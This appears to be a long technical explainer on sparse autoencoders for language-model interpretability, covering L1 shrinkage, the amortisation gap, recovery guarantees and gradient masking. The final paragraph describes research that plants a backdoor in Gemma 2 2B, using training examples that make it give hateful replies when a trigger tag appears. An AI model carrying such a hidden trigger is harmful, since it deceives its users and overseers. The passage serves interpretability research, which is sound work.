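The L1 rule gives exact zeros because its penalty has a slope of λ at f = 0. Raising f slightly from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of 2z, so when z is below λ/2 the total loss would rise and f stays at zero. A squared penalty, λf², has zero slope at f = 0, so its solution, z/(1 + λ), is positive whenever z is.

If all the decoder columns are at right angles, these formulas apply to each latent separately. With matching thresholds, L1 and the count then select the same latents, and differ only in that L1 reduces each activation by λ/2. But a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can't have all its columns at right angles, so L1 and the count can select different latents.

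### An encoder as one step of sparse coding

The proximal gradient method is a standard way to find a sparse code when columns overlap. It starts with every latent off, then repeatedly moves the code a small step down the gradient of the squared error and applies a threshold. The threshold comes from the penalty's proximal operator, which maps a vector z to the code f that minimises ‖f − z‖² plus the penalty.

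In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) worked out this operator for three penalties and obtained three familiar activation functions. Their loss multiplies the squared error by ½, so their thresholds of λ and √(2λ) become λ/2 and √λ in the notation used here.

| Penalty, with f ≥ 0 | Proximal operator |
|---|---|
| λ times the sum of activations | ReLU(z − λ/2) |
| λ times the number of active latents | JumpReLU with threshold √λ |
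| None for up to k active latents, infinite above k | TopK |

Starting from a code of zeros, a gradient step of size ½ gives z = Dᵀ(y − b), and applying the threshold completes one round of the algorithm. If we replace Dᵀ with a separately learned matrix E and −Dᵀb with a learned bias, we get the encoder of an SAE.

Zhu and colleagues treat the ordinary ReLU as soft thresholding with λ close to zero, and suggest that this weak penalty explains why JumpReLU and TopK do better. This explanation is unconvincing because the learned bias can subtract λ/2 for any λ. The common requirement that f ≥ 0 is a limitation, since opposites such as male and female then need separate latents. Zhu and colleagues drop this requirement in their variant, AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values.

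The sparse-coding algorithm would then run a second round, comparing each column with the residual instead of the whole target. This makes similar latents compete, which doesn't happen in a one-pass encoder.

### A target on which the sum and the count disagree

Suppose a dictionary contains five unit vectors in three dimensions: the axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the vectors d₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d₂ = (−0.8, 0, 0.6). If the target is x = (0.8, 1.8, 1.2) and b = 0, at least three non-negative codes reconstruct x exactly.

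| Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3·d₁ + 2·d₂ | 2 | 5 |
| d₁ + 1.2·e₂ + 1.2·e₃ | 3 | 3.4 |
| 0.8·e₁ + 1.8·e₂ + 1.2·e₃ | 3 | 3.8 |

The sparsest code uses d₁ and d₂, the only pair of columns that can produce x. But the code with the smallest L1 norm uses three latents. At λ = 0.1, its L1 loss is 0.34, compared with 0.5 for the sparsest code.

This happens because the contributions of d₁ and d₂ to the first coordinate mostly cancel. In the sparsest code, d₁ contributes 2.4 and d₂ contributes −1.6, leaving 0.8, but the L1 norm includes the full activations behind both. If d₁ and d₂ were real features with strengths 3 and 2, the code with the lowest L1 loss would show d₁ at no more than a third of its strength, miss d₂, and include two features that are absent.

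Tuning λ doesn't help, because the L1 penalty keeps d₂ off at every positive λ. As λ approaches zero, the best L1 code approaches d₁ + 1.2·e₂ + 1.2·e₃. As λ rises, e₃ switches off at 2.4, d₁ at 3.2 and e₂ at 3.6. If the penalty is instead λ per active latent, the code with d₁ and d₂ has the lowest loss for every λ below 2.08.

Simple methods that limit the count directly can also miss this code. The target's projections onto e₁, e₂, e₃, d₁ and d₂ are 0.8, 1.8, 1.2, 1.72 and 0.08. A one-step encoder that uses the transposed dictionary and keeps the two largest values selects e₂ and d₁. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm, repeatedly adds the column closest to the current residual and refits the activations. It selects e₂, then e₃, then e₁, giving the code in the table's last row.

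### When L1 finds the right latents

For a known dictionary, the L1 penalty leaves latent j off exactly when dⱼ · r is at most λ/2, where dⱼ is the latent's dictionary vector and r is the residual with the latent off. As its activation increases from zero, the squared error initially changes at a rate of −2dⱼ · r and the penalty rises at a rate of λ, so turning the latent on reduces the total loss only if 2dⱼ · r is greater than λ.

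Suppose only d₁ and d₂ are active in the example above. The penalty makes both activations a little too small, which leaves the residual (λ/2) × (0, 1.67, 1.67). Its projections onto e₂ and e₃ are each 1.67 times λ/2, the limit above which an inactive feature switches on, so both become active. Lowering λ shrinks the residual and the limit by the same factor, so no λ gives the sparsest code.

The irrepresentable condition requires this ratio to be below 1 for every latent that should be off. If it holds and the true activations are large enough compared with λ and the noise, minimising the L1 loss selects exactly the right latents. The condition depends on which latents are active. If the true code uses d₁, e₂ and e₃, the ratio is 0.5 for e₁ and 0.2 for d₂, so L1 would recover that code correctly.

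Researchers don't know in advance which latents should be active, so they want a guarantee that covers every possible set. One classical guarantee uses the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two of its columns. If a target without noise has an exact code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active latents, that code is the sparsest one and also has the smallest L1 norm. In the example μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent.

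A guarantee for 40 active latents would require a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013. But 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions can't have all their pairwise cosines below 0.032, so a dictionary of that size can have this kind of guarantee for at most 15 active latents.

Recovery can still succeed where this guarantee fails, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible combination of latents. A weaker condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code. Random directions usually satisfy it in relatively few dimensions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 920 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, are enough to recover 100 active features out of a million. They estimate that a purely linear readout needs about 20,000, more than the 4,096 dimensions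 of a typical language model.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a coherence of 0.99 in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M and 1.000 in those trained on Llama 3.1 8B, so the columns of these dictionaries include near-duplicates and are not random directions. Chaudhry and colleagues write that language-model dictionaries necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition because they are overcomplete (they have more columns than dimensions). That claim is too strong, since the five-column dictionary above is overcomplete and satisfies the condition for some sets of latents. But the more the columns overlap, the fewer such sets there are.

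Strong overlap also means that a small change in the input can change the best L1 code abruptly. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a one-layer encoder cannot reproduce these abrupt changes, and they attribute dead latents to the same instability.

### The amortisation gap

Machine-learning researchers call an SAE's one-pass encoder amortised because the computation used to train it is spread over all the codes it produces. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as sparse coding restricted to the codes its encoder can produce. The amortisation gap is the difference between these codes and the best available codes.

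O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap cannot be zero for a one-layer encoder. For example, take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. An encoder that uses the same directions reads a single active feature perfectly, because the other two pre-activations are −0.5 and the ReLU removes them. But if two features are active at strength 1, each has a pre-activation of only 0.5, because the other subtracts 0.5. The input still contains enough information to recover the correct code, since no other non-negative code with at most two active latents reconstructs it.

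The proof shows that no choice of weights avoids the problem. Suppose a linear map followed by a ReLU recovered every code with up to two active features. When only feature i is active, the pre-activation of latent i must equal the feature's strength. When feature j is also active, its effect adds to that pre-activation, so the strength is still correct only if the effect is zero. Since this holds for every pair of features, each feature can affect only its own latent. The encoder would then have N independent outputs, which is impossible because its input has only M dimensions and M is smaller than N.

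The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it is compatible with earlier results in which one-layer encoders recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution. It also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how large the gap is in practice.

They first used artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They measured the average correlation between true and recovered activations.

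- With the true codes available as training targets, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the gap was slightly wider.
- With the true dictionary supplied but not the codes, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Optimising the code separately for each input did best.
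- When both had to be learned, full sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Separate optimisation for each input gave little improvement when it used the SAE's own dictionary.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens. One used the usual encoder, one used an encoder with a hidden layer, and one used an iterative solver with 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents from each dictionary, and another instance of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent. The F1 score measures the accuracy of these predictions from 0 to 1.

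| Encoder | Normalised error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. The F1 scores don't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder might find features the network cannot access, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it. The scores also come only from each latent's strongest activations. The iterative solver's result is weak evidence about sparse coding in general, because O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised the solver for this scale. They can't yet explain why the hidden layer helped so much.

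### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An L1 penalty can work very well when the dictionary is right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether replacing the encoder after training helps, as it should if the encoder is the main problem. They used artificial data with up to 10,000 features and replaced the encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that minimises the L1 loss for each input. With the true dictionary, the recovered codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones on familiar combinations of features, and at least 0.83 on combinations withheld from training.

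Running FISTA on the dictionaries that SAEs had learned barely improved recovery, because many of the columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no encoder can correct. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary, did much better on small problems. With 100 features, it reached a correlation of about 0.98 after 1,000 training examples, and SAEs did not match this even with more data. With 5,000 features, classical dictionary learning also failed, and its columns had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true directions.

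Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case in which the encoder was the bottleneck. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same artificial data, with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions. The two dictionaries in a pair were very similar, but only 49% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. Applying orthogonal matching pursuit to the same dictionaries raised this agreement to 91%. When they trained SAEs with a five-step encoder that feeds each code back into the next step, the agreement was 99.7% and the reconstruction error almost disappeared.

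These results are compatible because a better encoder helps when the dictionary is nearly right but can't make up for a bad one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that during training the dictionary learns from the codes the encoder produces, so errors in the codes can lead to errors in the dictionary. A stronger encoder may therefore help more during training than afterwards.

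The benefit is less clear on real activations. In Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement between training runs fell from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Real activations may also lack the sparse structure of the artificial data.

Solving for every code separately is also slow. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionaries. With an ordinary dense dictionary, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster. In a dictionary with few connections per latent, the two methods' sets of active latents overlapped by about 82%, and refitting the activations reduced the relative error by 0.024.

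## Why does the penalty make activations too small, and by how much?

The L1 penalty makes active latents weaker than the features they represent, even with the right dictionary and a perfect encoder. Longer training doesn't remove this shrinkage (also called feature suppression), because the activations that minimize the loss are themselves too small.

### A single latent

Suppose a feature is present with true strength g, one latent's decoder column is a unit vector in the feature's direction, and no other latent is active. If the activation is δ below g, the squared error is δ², but the penalty is λδ lower than at full strength. At λ = 0.4, a shortfall of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the error and takes 0.004 off the penalty. A small enough shortfall therefore lowers the total loss, so full strength is never optimal. The soft threshold from the previous section, with g in place of the projection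 z, gives the best activation as g − λ/2, or zero if g is below λ/2.

| True strength g | Activation at λ = 0.4 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 100% |

Every feature strong enough to stay active loses the same 0.2, so the weakest of them lose the largest share of their strength. This also distorts comparisons between features. The first feature in the table is four times as strong as the second, but its activation is six times as large. Shrinking the first two activations doesn't make the code easier to read, because the same latents are still active.

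Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, give the best activation as g − cd/2, where d is the number of dimensions. This is the same as g − λ/2 in the shared formula, with λ = cd, because they, like Bricken and colleagues, average the squared error over the d dimensions. In their experiments c was 0.002 and d was 512, so λ was 1.024 and an isolated latent's activation should shrink by 0.512. With the same c in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it would shrink by 4.1.

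### Latents that overlap

When several latents are active, the amount each one loses depends on the angles between their columns. Let D contain only the columns of the active latents, and let δ now be the list of their shortfalls. The squared error is ‖Dδ‖² and the saving on the penalty is λ times the sum of the shortfalls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

δ = (λ/2)(DᵀD)⁻¹**1**

where **1** is a list of ones. The formula assumes that all these latents stay active, that no others switch on, and that no active column is a combination of the rest.

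For two latents whose columns have cosine c, the penalty reduces each activation by λ/(2(1 + c)). At λ = 0.4, the reduction is 0.2 if the columns are at right angles, 0.13 if c = 0.5, and 0.4 if c = −0.5. If the columns point in similar directions, the errors from shrinking both latents add up, so the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity shrinks them less. If the columns point in partly opposite directions, the errors partly cancel, so the same shrinkage harms reconstruction less. As c approaches −1, the reduction grows until at least one of the latents switches off.

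With three or more latents, one of them can come out too strong. For example, if three latents have columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and are all active at a strength of 1, then at λ = 0.4 the first two each lose 0.29 and the third gains 0.14. The increase in the third latent replaces part of the other two, which lowers the total activity. Under these assumptions the total always falls, but individual activations can rise or fall, so a measurement of shrinkage has to average over many latents.

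### Shrinkage in trained dictionaries

The true strengths are unknown in a real network, so researchers look for shrinkage in the reconstructions. Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors. In the last layer, they were 99.5% as long.

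A reconstruction's length alone is an unreliable measure of how much the penalty shrinks activations, because a reconstruction can also be too short when the dictionary is missing a feature. For example, if the target is (4, 3) and the dictionary has only the column (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (4, 0). This is 20% shorter than the target, even though its one activation is correct.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure that avoids this problem. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which all the reconstructions should be divided to minimise the squared error. It works out as

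γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂ · x)

For the reconstruction (4, 0), γ is 16/16 = 1, which correctly indicates no shrinkage. For the shrunken reconstruction (3.2, 0), γ is 10.24/12.8 = 0.8. In a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for ordinary L1 SAEs and fell further as λ rose. Both results match the formula for a single latent. They also found shrinkage in the larger Pythia-2.8B.

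The amount of shrinkage varies a good deal between models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports γ for SAEs trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer of two small language models, one that plays chess and one that plays Othello. Typical values were about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so the best correction would enlarge the reconstructions by about 2% and 25% respectively. The paper suggests that differences between the models or their data may be responsible. Values were unstable for SAEs with almost no active latents, which the researchers treat as degenerate cases.

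A γ near 1 doesn't guarantee that the individual activations are accurate, because γ rescales the whole reconstruction, including the constant vector b, which the penalty doesn't apply to. If b has length 10 and is at right angles to a latent's direction, γ is still 0.998 when that latent's activation falls from 1 to 0.5.

### Freezing the active latents

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for SAEs that examines the activations directly. They ran the encoder and recorded which latents were active on each input. Keeping that selection and the decoder fixed, they then adjusted only the sizes of the active latents to minimise the squared error, without a penalty and without allowing negative values. Gao and colleagues trace the idea of refitting a selected set to earlier methods in statistics and sparse coding, including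 the relaxed lasso.

The error cannot rise, since the original sizes are still available to the optimiser. The informative result is whether the sizes grow on average, as they should if the penalty has made them too small. A TopK SAE is a useful comparison because it has no penalty on size.

Gao and colleagues found that refitting increased the activations of SAEs trained with ReLU and L1 on average, but not those of TopK SAEs. It also changed the TopK activations less. Refitting improved the reconstructions of both kinds of SAE, and it improved the language model's predictions when these reconstructions replaced its activation vectors. However, it closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the L1 and TopK SAEs, so activations that were too small were not the only reason the L1 SAEs were worse.

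Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and had learned to represent only 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's hidden activations, then compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE at nearly the same sparsity on 5,000 held-out activation vectors.

| SAE | Average active latents | Error removed by refitting | Average change in size |
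|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The last column is clear evidence of shrinkage. The L1 activations were too small by a consistent amount, while the TopK activations were unbiased on average.

The 91.2% is harder to interpret. Bal describes it as the share of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap that refitting closed, but refitting also removed 64.8% of the TopK SAE's error, where there was no shrinkage to correct. A one-pass encoder makes some activations too large and others too small, and refitting corrects both. Refitting was also easy here because it could adjust about four activations to match a vector of only eight numbers. In a language model, it might adjust 40 activations to match a vector of 768.

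If we apply the two percentages to the average errors that Bal reports for the same settings, refitting leaves the L1 SAE with an error of about 0.0013 and the TopK SAE with about 0.0037. The L1 SAE would then be the more accurate of the two in Bal's toy experiment, whereas it remained less accurate in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Bal's study is small and was done by a single independent researcher, so it is better evidence that shrinkage exists than of how large its effect is in a real model.

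*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses this kind of refit, but replaces the gradient steps with an exact solver and discards any solution that fails a set of numerical checks. Even an exact solver can't recover meaningful activation sizes if two active columns are nearly identical, because shifting activity from one to the other barely changes the reconstruction.

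### Repairs after training

Refitting every input separately is slow, so Wright and Sharkey tried to correct the trained SAE itself. They multiplied each latent's activation by a trainable scale and continued training on 100 million tokens without the sparsity penalty. They froze the encoder so that the same latents fired on the same inputs as before. In one version they trained only the scales, and in another they also trained the decoder.

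They measured the effect on the reconstruction error and on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Replacing Pythia-70M's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises its perplexity, and a good repair should undo some of that rise.

| Parts trained without the penalty | Fall in squared error | Share of the perplexity rise undone |
|---|---|---|
| Scales only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
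| Scales and decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Continuing the original training for the same number of tokens had almost no effect, so the gains came from removing the penalty. Training the decoder as well raised the average reconstruction length in the first five layers to 92–98% of the original. Missing features also shorten a reconstruction, so the remaining shortfall may not be shrinkage.

These gains are modest partly because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each activation, and multiplying by a single scale can't undo that at every strength. Suppose a latent's feature sometimes has strength 2.0 and sometimes 0.5. At λ = 0.4 its activations are 1.8 and 0.3. The first needs a scale of 1.11 and the second a scale of 1.67, but the latent has only one. If the two strengths are equally common, the best compromise is 1.13, which gives 2.03 and 0.34, so the strong activations are nearly right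 but the weak ones are still about a third too small.

Wright and Sharkey also checked whether the corrections in layer 5 followed the formula. Latents with weaker activations needed larger scales, as predicted. The amount added to each activation was almost uncorrelated with activation strength (−0.08), as expected if every latent loses about the same amount. The formula also predicts that a feature's frequency makes no difference, but latents that fired more often received larger corrections, with a correlation of 0.57 between the amount added and the logarithm of the frequency.

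The constant vector b, which their derivation leaves out, could explain a little of this correlation. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on a share p of inputs and is absent from the rest. If training can adjust b too, the best b includes a little of the feature's direction, so the latent contributes less to the reconstruction. Its activation is then too small by λ/(2(1 − p)) instead of λ/2. For a feature present on half of all inputs, this doubles the shortfall. But a typical latent in layer 5 fired on about 2.5% of tokens, where the difference is under 3%, so most of the correlation must have another cause.

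Regression dilution may cause some of the underestimation, independently of the penalty. This is the statistical effect in which noise in the input to a regression makes the fitted coefficient too small. Wright and Sharkey suspect that rare latents suffer from it most, because overlapping features accidentally cause a larger share of their activations. A repair that leaves the encoder frozen can't remove this noise.

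Other researchers soon adopted the repair. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents before pruning. After training them with an L1 penalty, the researchers deleted every latent whose activation never reached 1. They then froze the encoders and tuned the decoders and a scale for each latent on the squared error alone. Because they pruned while the activations were still shrunken, they could have deleted latents that would have reached 1 after the repair.

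### What the repairs can't restore

The feature with strength 0.15 in the first table has an activation of zero, so rescaling cannot recover it. Wright and Sharkey found that every version of training the encoder without the penalty too made far more latents active. Without the penalty, nothing in the loss discourages the encoder from turning on any latent that slightly reduces the error. The repair therefore has to keep the original selection of latents, including its mistakes, to preserve the sparsity that made the code readable.

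The penalty can also change the decoder's directions, and correcting the activation sizes after training doesn't undo this. Suppose two latents with decoder columns d₁ and d₂ at right angles are active together, and each activation is λ/2 too small. The residual is then (λ/2)(d₁ + d₂). During training, the decoder's gradient moves each active column towards the residual, so d₁ turns slightly towards d₂ and d₂ towards d₁. These small turns can add up if the two latents often fire together.

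Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much this limit matters in the one-layer model. They froze an ordinary L1 SAE, including its selection of active latents, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's size. Unlike a scale alone, an offset can add back the fixed amount that the penalty subtracts. These adjustments corrected the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of their Gated SAE's improvement. The Gated SAE computes the selection of latents and their sizes separately and applies the penalty only to the selection. Both SAEs had the same number of latents, so the Gated SAE's remaining advantage suggests it learned better encoder and decoder directions.

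Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoder without the penalty, which can correct some of the directions. The directions hardly changed, with an average cosine of 0.983 between the old and new decoder columns. This does not mean that the original directions were nearly right, because the encoder that selected the latents still came from the original training.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) corrects the shrinkage during training. For each input, an iterative solver first selects the active latents with the L1 penalty. A second step refits their sizes without the penalty, and the decoder then learns from the refitted values. The shrunken sizes therefore don't enter the decoder's updates, but the penalty still determines which latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that even after shrinkage has been reduced, the features' true directions can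 remain uncertain if features tend to occur together or several dictionaries fit equally well.

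## Why does a latent that is off receive no training signal?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight of an SAE according to how a small change in that weight would change the loss. When a latent's pre-activation is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and any small enough change to the latent's weights leaves that output at zero. The loss on that input therefore doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. This holds even if the latent's feature is present and the reconstruction is badly wrong without it.

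Gradient masking here means that a latent which is off on an input gets no gradient from that input. SAE researchers have no settled name for this, and the phrase is better known from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a defence causes gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for constructing such inputs. For example, a classifier's output can saturate so far that the loss and its gradient are both zero. An attacker who follows gradients then fails, and the defence looks stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why defences appear to work and are later broken. In an SAE, the missing gradient is with respect to the latent's weights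 rather than the input.

### The gradients of a ReLU latent

Suppose every decoder column has length one, and let latent i have encoder row eᵢ and bias aᵢ, so that zᵢ = eᵢ · x + aᵢ. (If the encoder subtracts b from its input, x − b replaces x below.) Raising the activation fᵢ changes the penalty at a rate of λ and the squared error at a rate of −2dᵢ · r. The activation changes at the same rate as zᵢ when zᵢ is positive and doesn't change when zᵢ is negative. Multiplying these rates together gives

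gradient for eᵢ = **1**[zᵢ > 0] · (λ − 2dᵢ · r) · x

where **1**[zᵢ > 0] is 1 if the latent is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient for the bias aᵢ is the same without the factor x. For the decoder column,

gradient for dᵢ = −2fᵢ r

When a latent is off, the gradients for its encoder and decoder weights are both zero. The encoder gradient is zero because the ReLU is flat below zero, as Chaudhry and colleagues also point out, and the decoder gradient is zero because the latent's decoder column contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

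When the factor λ − 2dᵢ · r is negative for an off latent, turning the latent on would lower the loss. An iterative sparse-coding algorithm uses this factor in every round, but in an SAE the ReLU multiplies it by zero, so training cannot use it.

For an active latent, the factor is zero when dᵢ · r = λ/2, so its activation settles there. The λ/2 left in the residual is the shrinkage described earlier. A one-pass encoder usually can't reach this point on every input. But once training has converged, the bias gradient averages zero, so dᵢ · r must average λ/2 over the inputs where the latent is on.

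### A needless firing and a missed one

In this example, λ = 0.4, b = 0, and the decoder columns are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Latent 1 works well and has an activation of 1.8 whenever its feature has strength 2. Latent 2 has a poor encoder, with e₂ = (0.25, −0.4) and a₂ = 0. It fires on an input that lacks its feature and stays off on one that contains it.

| | Needless firing | Missed firing |
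|---|---|---|
| Input x, also the target | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Pre-activation z₂ | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Code f | (1.8, 0.5) | (1.8, 0) |
| Residual r | (0.2, −0.5) | (0.2, 2) |
| λ − 2d₂ · r | 1.4 | −3.6 |
| Gradient for e₂ | (2.8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Loss | 1.21 | 4.76 |
| Loss with the best f₂ | 0.76 | 1.52 |

Training corrects the needless firing quickly. With a learning rate of 0.05 and the decoder held fixed, z₂ on the first input falls from 0.5 to 0.15 after one step and to −0.025 after two, which turns the latent off. The loss from the missed firing is about seven times as large, 3.24 against 0.45, but training does not correct it. The gradient for e₂ would still be zero if the second feature had strength 20 instead of 2.

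In this example, correcting the first mistake makes the second one worse. The two steps lower e₂ to (0.04, −0.4) and a₂ to −0.105, which lowers z₂ on the second input from −0.3 to −0.825. The latent should fire on this input but is now further from doing so, and the input provides no gradient to raise z₂.

The large residual on the second input still affects training through the weights of other latents. The gradient for d₁ is −2 × 1.8 × (0.2, 2) = (−0.72, −7.2), so gradient descent turns d₁ towards the second feature. If the two features often occur together, latent 1 can come to represent a mixture of them.

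### Help from other inputs

A latent that wrongly stays off on x can still learn to fire on it, because the latent uses the same weights on every input. If latent 2 fires too weakly on another input x′, training raises its pre-activation on x′, and the same step raises it on x too, as long as x · x′ + 1 is positive. If the encoder subtracts b, changes in b also shift the pre-activations of latents that are off.

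A latent that is off on every input can recover only through these accidental shifts, and many never do. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, gives such dead latents a gradient by training them to reconstruct the residual. In the version described in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), this gradient reaches only the selected dead latents' weights and the shared bias. A latent counts as dead after going unselected on 10 million activation vectors, and at the recorded checkpoints no run had more than three dead latents out of 16,384. AuxK therefore gives no gradient to a latent that is off on the current input but fires regularly on others. Gradient masking affects nearly all latents on nearly all inputs, even in a dictionary with almost no dead latents.

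### TopK

In a TopK SAE, the k latents with the largest pre-activations each get an encoder gradient of −2(dᵢ · r)x. This gradient has no λ term, so an active latent settles where dᵢ · r is zero, and TopK avoids shrinkage. The other latents still get no gradient. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the average latent receives a gradient from one token in 1,024.

Each latent receives less training signal as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-2 small grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. By that rule, a dictionary 16 times as large needs only 5.3 times as many tokens, so each latent is active on about a third as many tokens during training. They note that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens from which each latent learns would approach zero.

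With TopK, a latent that narrowly misses selection can still become active. When training pushes a needlessly active latent below the next-largest pre-activation, the next latent replaces it and starts to receive gradients. But a latent ranked far below the cutoff, say 5,000th, receives no gradient, even if the residual points exactly along its decoder column.

### A threshold with no slope

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with JumpReLU latents in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Each latent has its own learned threshold θᵢ, and the loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. A latent's encoder row gets a gradient only when the latent is on. That gradient comes only from the squared error, because the count of active latents has zero slope.

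The threshold θᵢ has the same problem. If θᵢ = 2 and zᵢ = 2.5, raising the threshold to 2.1 does not change the loss. The loss jumps when the threshold passes 2.5, but on any single input its gradient with respect to θᵢ is zero almost everywhere.

The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly. Raising θᵢ slightly turns the latent off on the few inputs whose pre-activations lie just above it. On each of these, the squared error changes by 2θᵢdᵢ · r, where r is taken halfway between the residuals with the latent on and off, and the penalty falls by λ. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

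(average of 2θᵢdᵢ · r where zᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × p(θᵢ)

where p(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. If the latent is alone and its pre-activation equals the target's projection onto its column, dᵢ · r is θᵢ/2 at the halfway point. The bracket becomes θᵢ² − λ, which is zero at the hard threshold derived earlier, θᵢ = √λ.

A training batch almost never contains an input exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use inputs within a window of width ε around it. Their straight-through estimator uses the real step in the forward pass and substitutes an artificial slope in the backward pass, equal to 1/ε inside the window and zero outside. They show that this estimates the gradient of the average loss.

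A small ε makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall in the window, while a large ε biases it by including many inputs too far from the threshold to represent what happens there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 worked well on normalised activations, though few inputs fall in a window that narrow. If the density at the threshold were 0.1, a batch of 4,096 tokens would have only 0.4 inputs in the window on average.

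The straight-through estimator helps with a missed firing only if the pre-activation is just below the threshold, so a latent well below its threshold gets no training signal. For a latent just below, the threshold moves down if firing would reduce the error by more than λ. The encoder row still gets no gradient, and because the threshold is the same for every input, lowering it can also cause needless firings on other inputs. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends a later variant of JumpReLU but reports that most practitioners prefer BatchTopK because it is much easier to train.

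### Smooth surrogates, and a test in an adapter

Another approach keeps the hard selection in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth surrogate function in the backward pass, so that unselected latents also get a gradient. This gradient is biased. Slightly increasing an unselected latent's pre-activation usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the true gradient is zero, but the surrogate gradient is not. JumpReLU's estimator approximates the gradient of the average loss, whereas a smooth surrogate generally has no such justification.

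*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) compared three backward passes for training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a frozen model's behaviour. Wherever the adapter is attached, only the eight largest of its 64 latents are active on each token. The experiment used Gemma 2 2B and 10,500 training examples, 500 of which taught the model a backdoor, a hateful reply given only when a trigger tag appears in the prompt.

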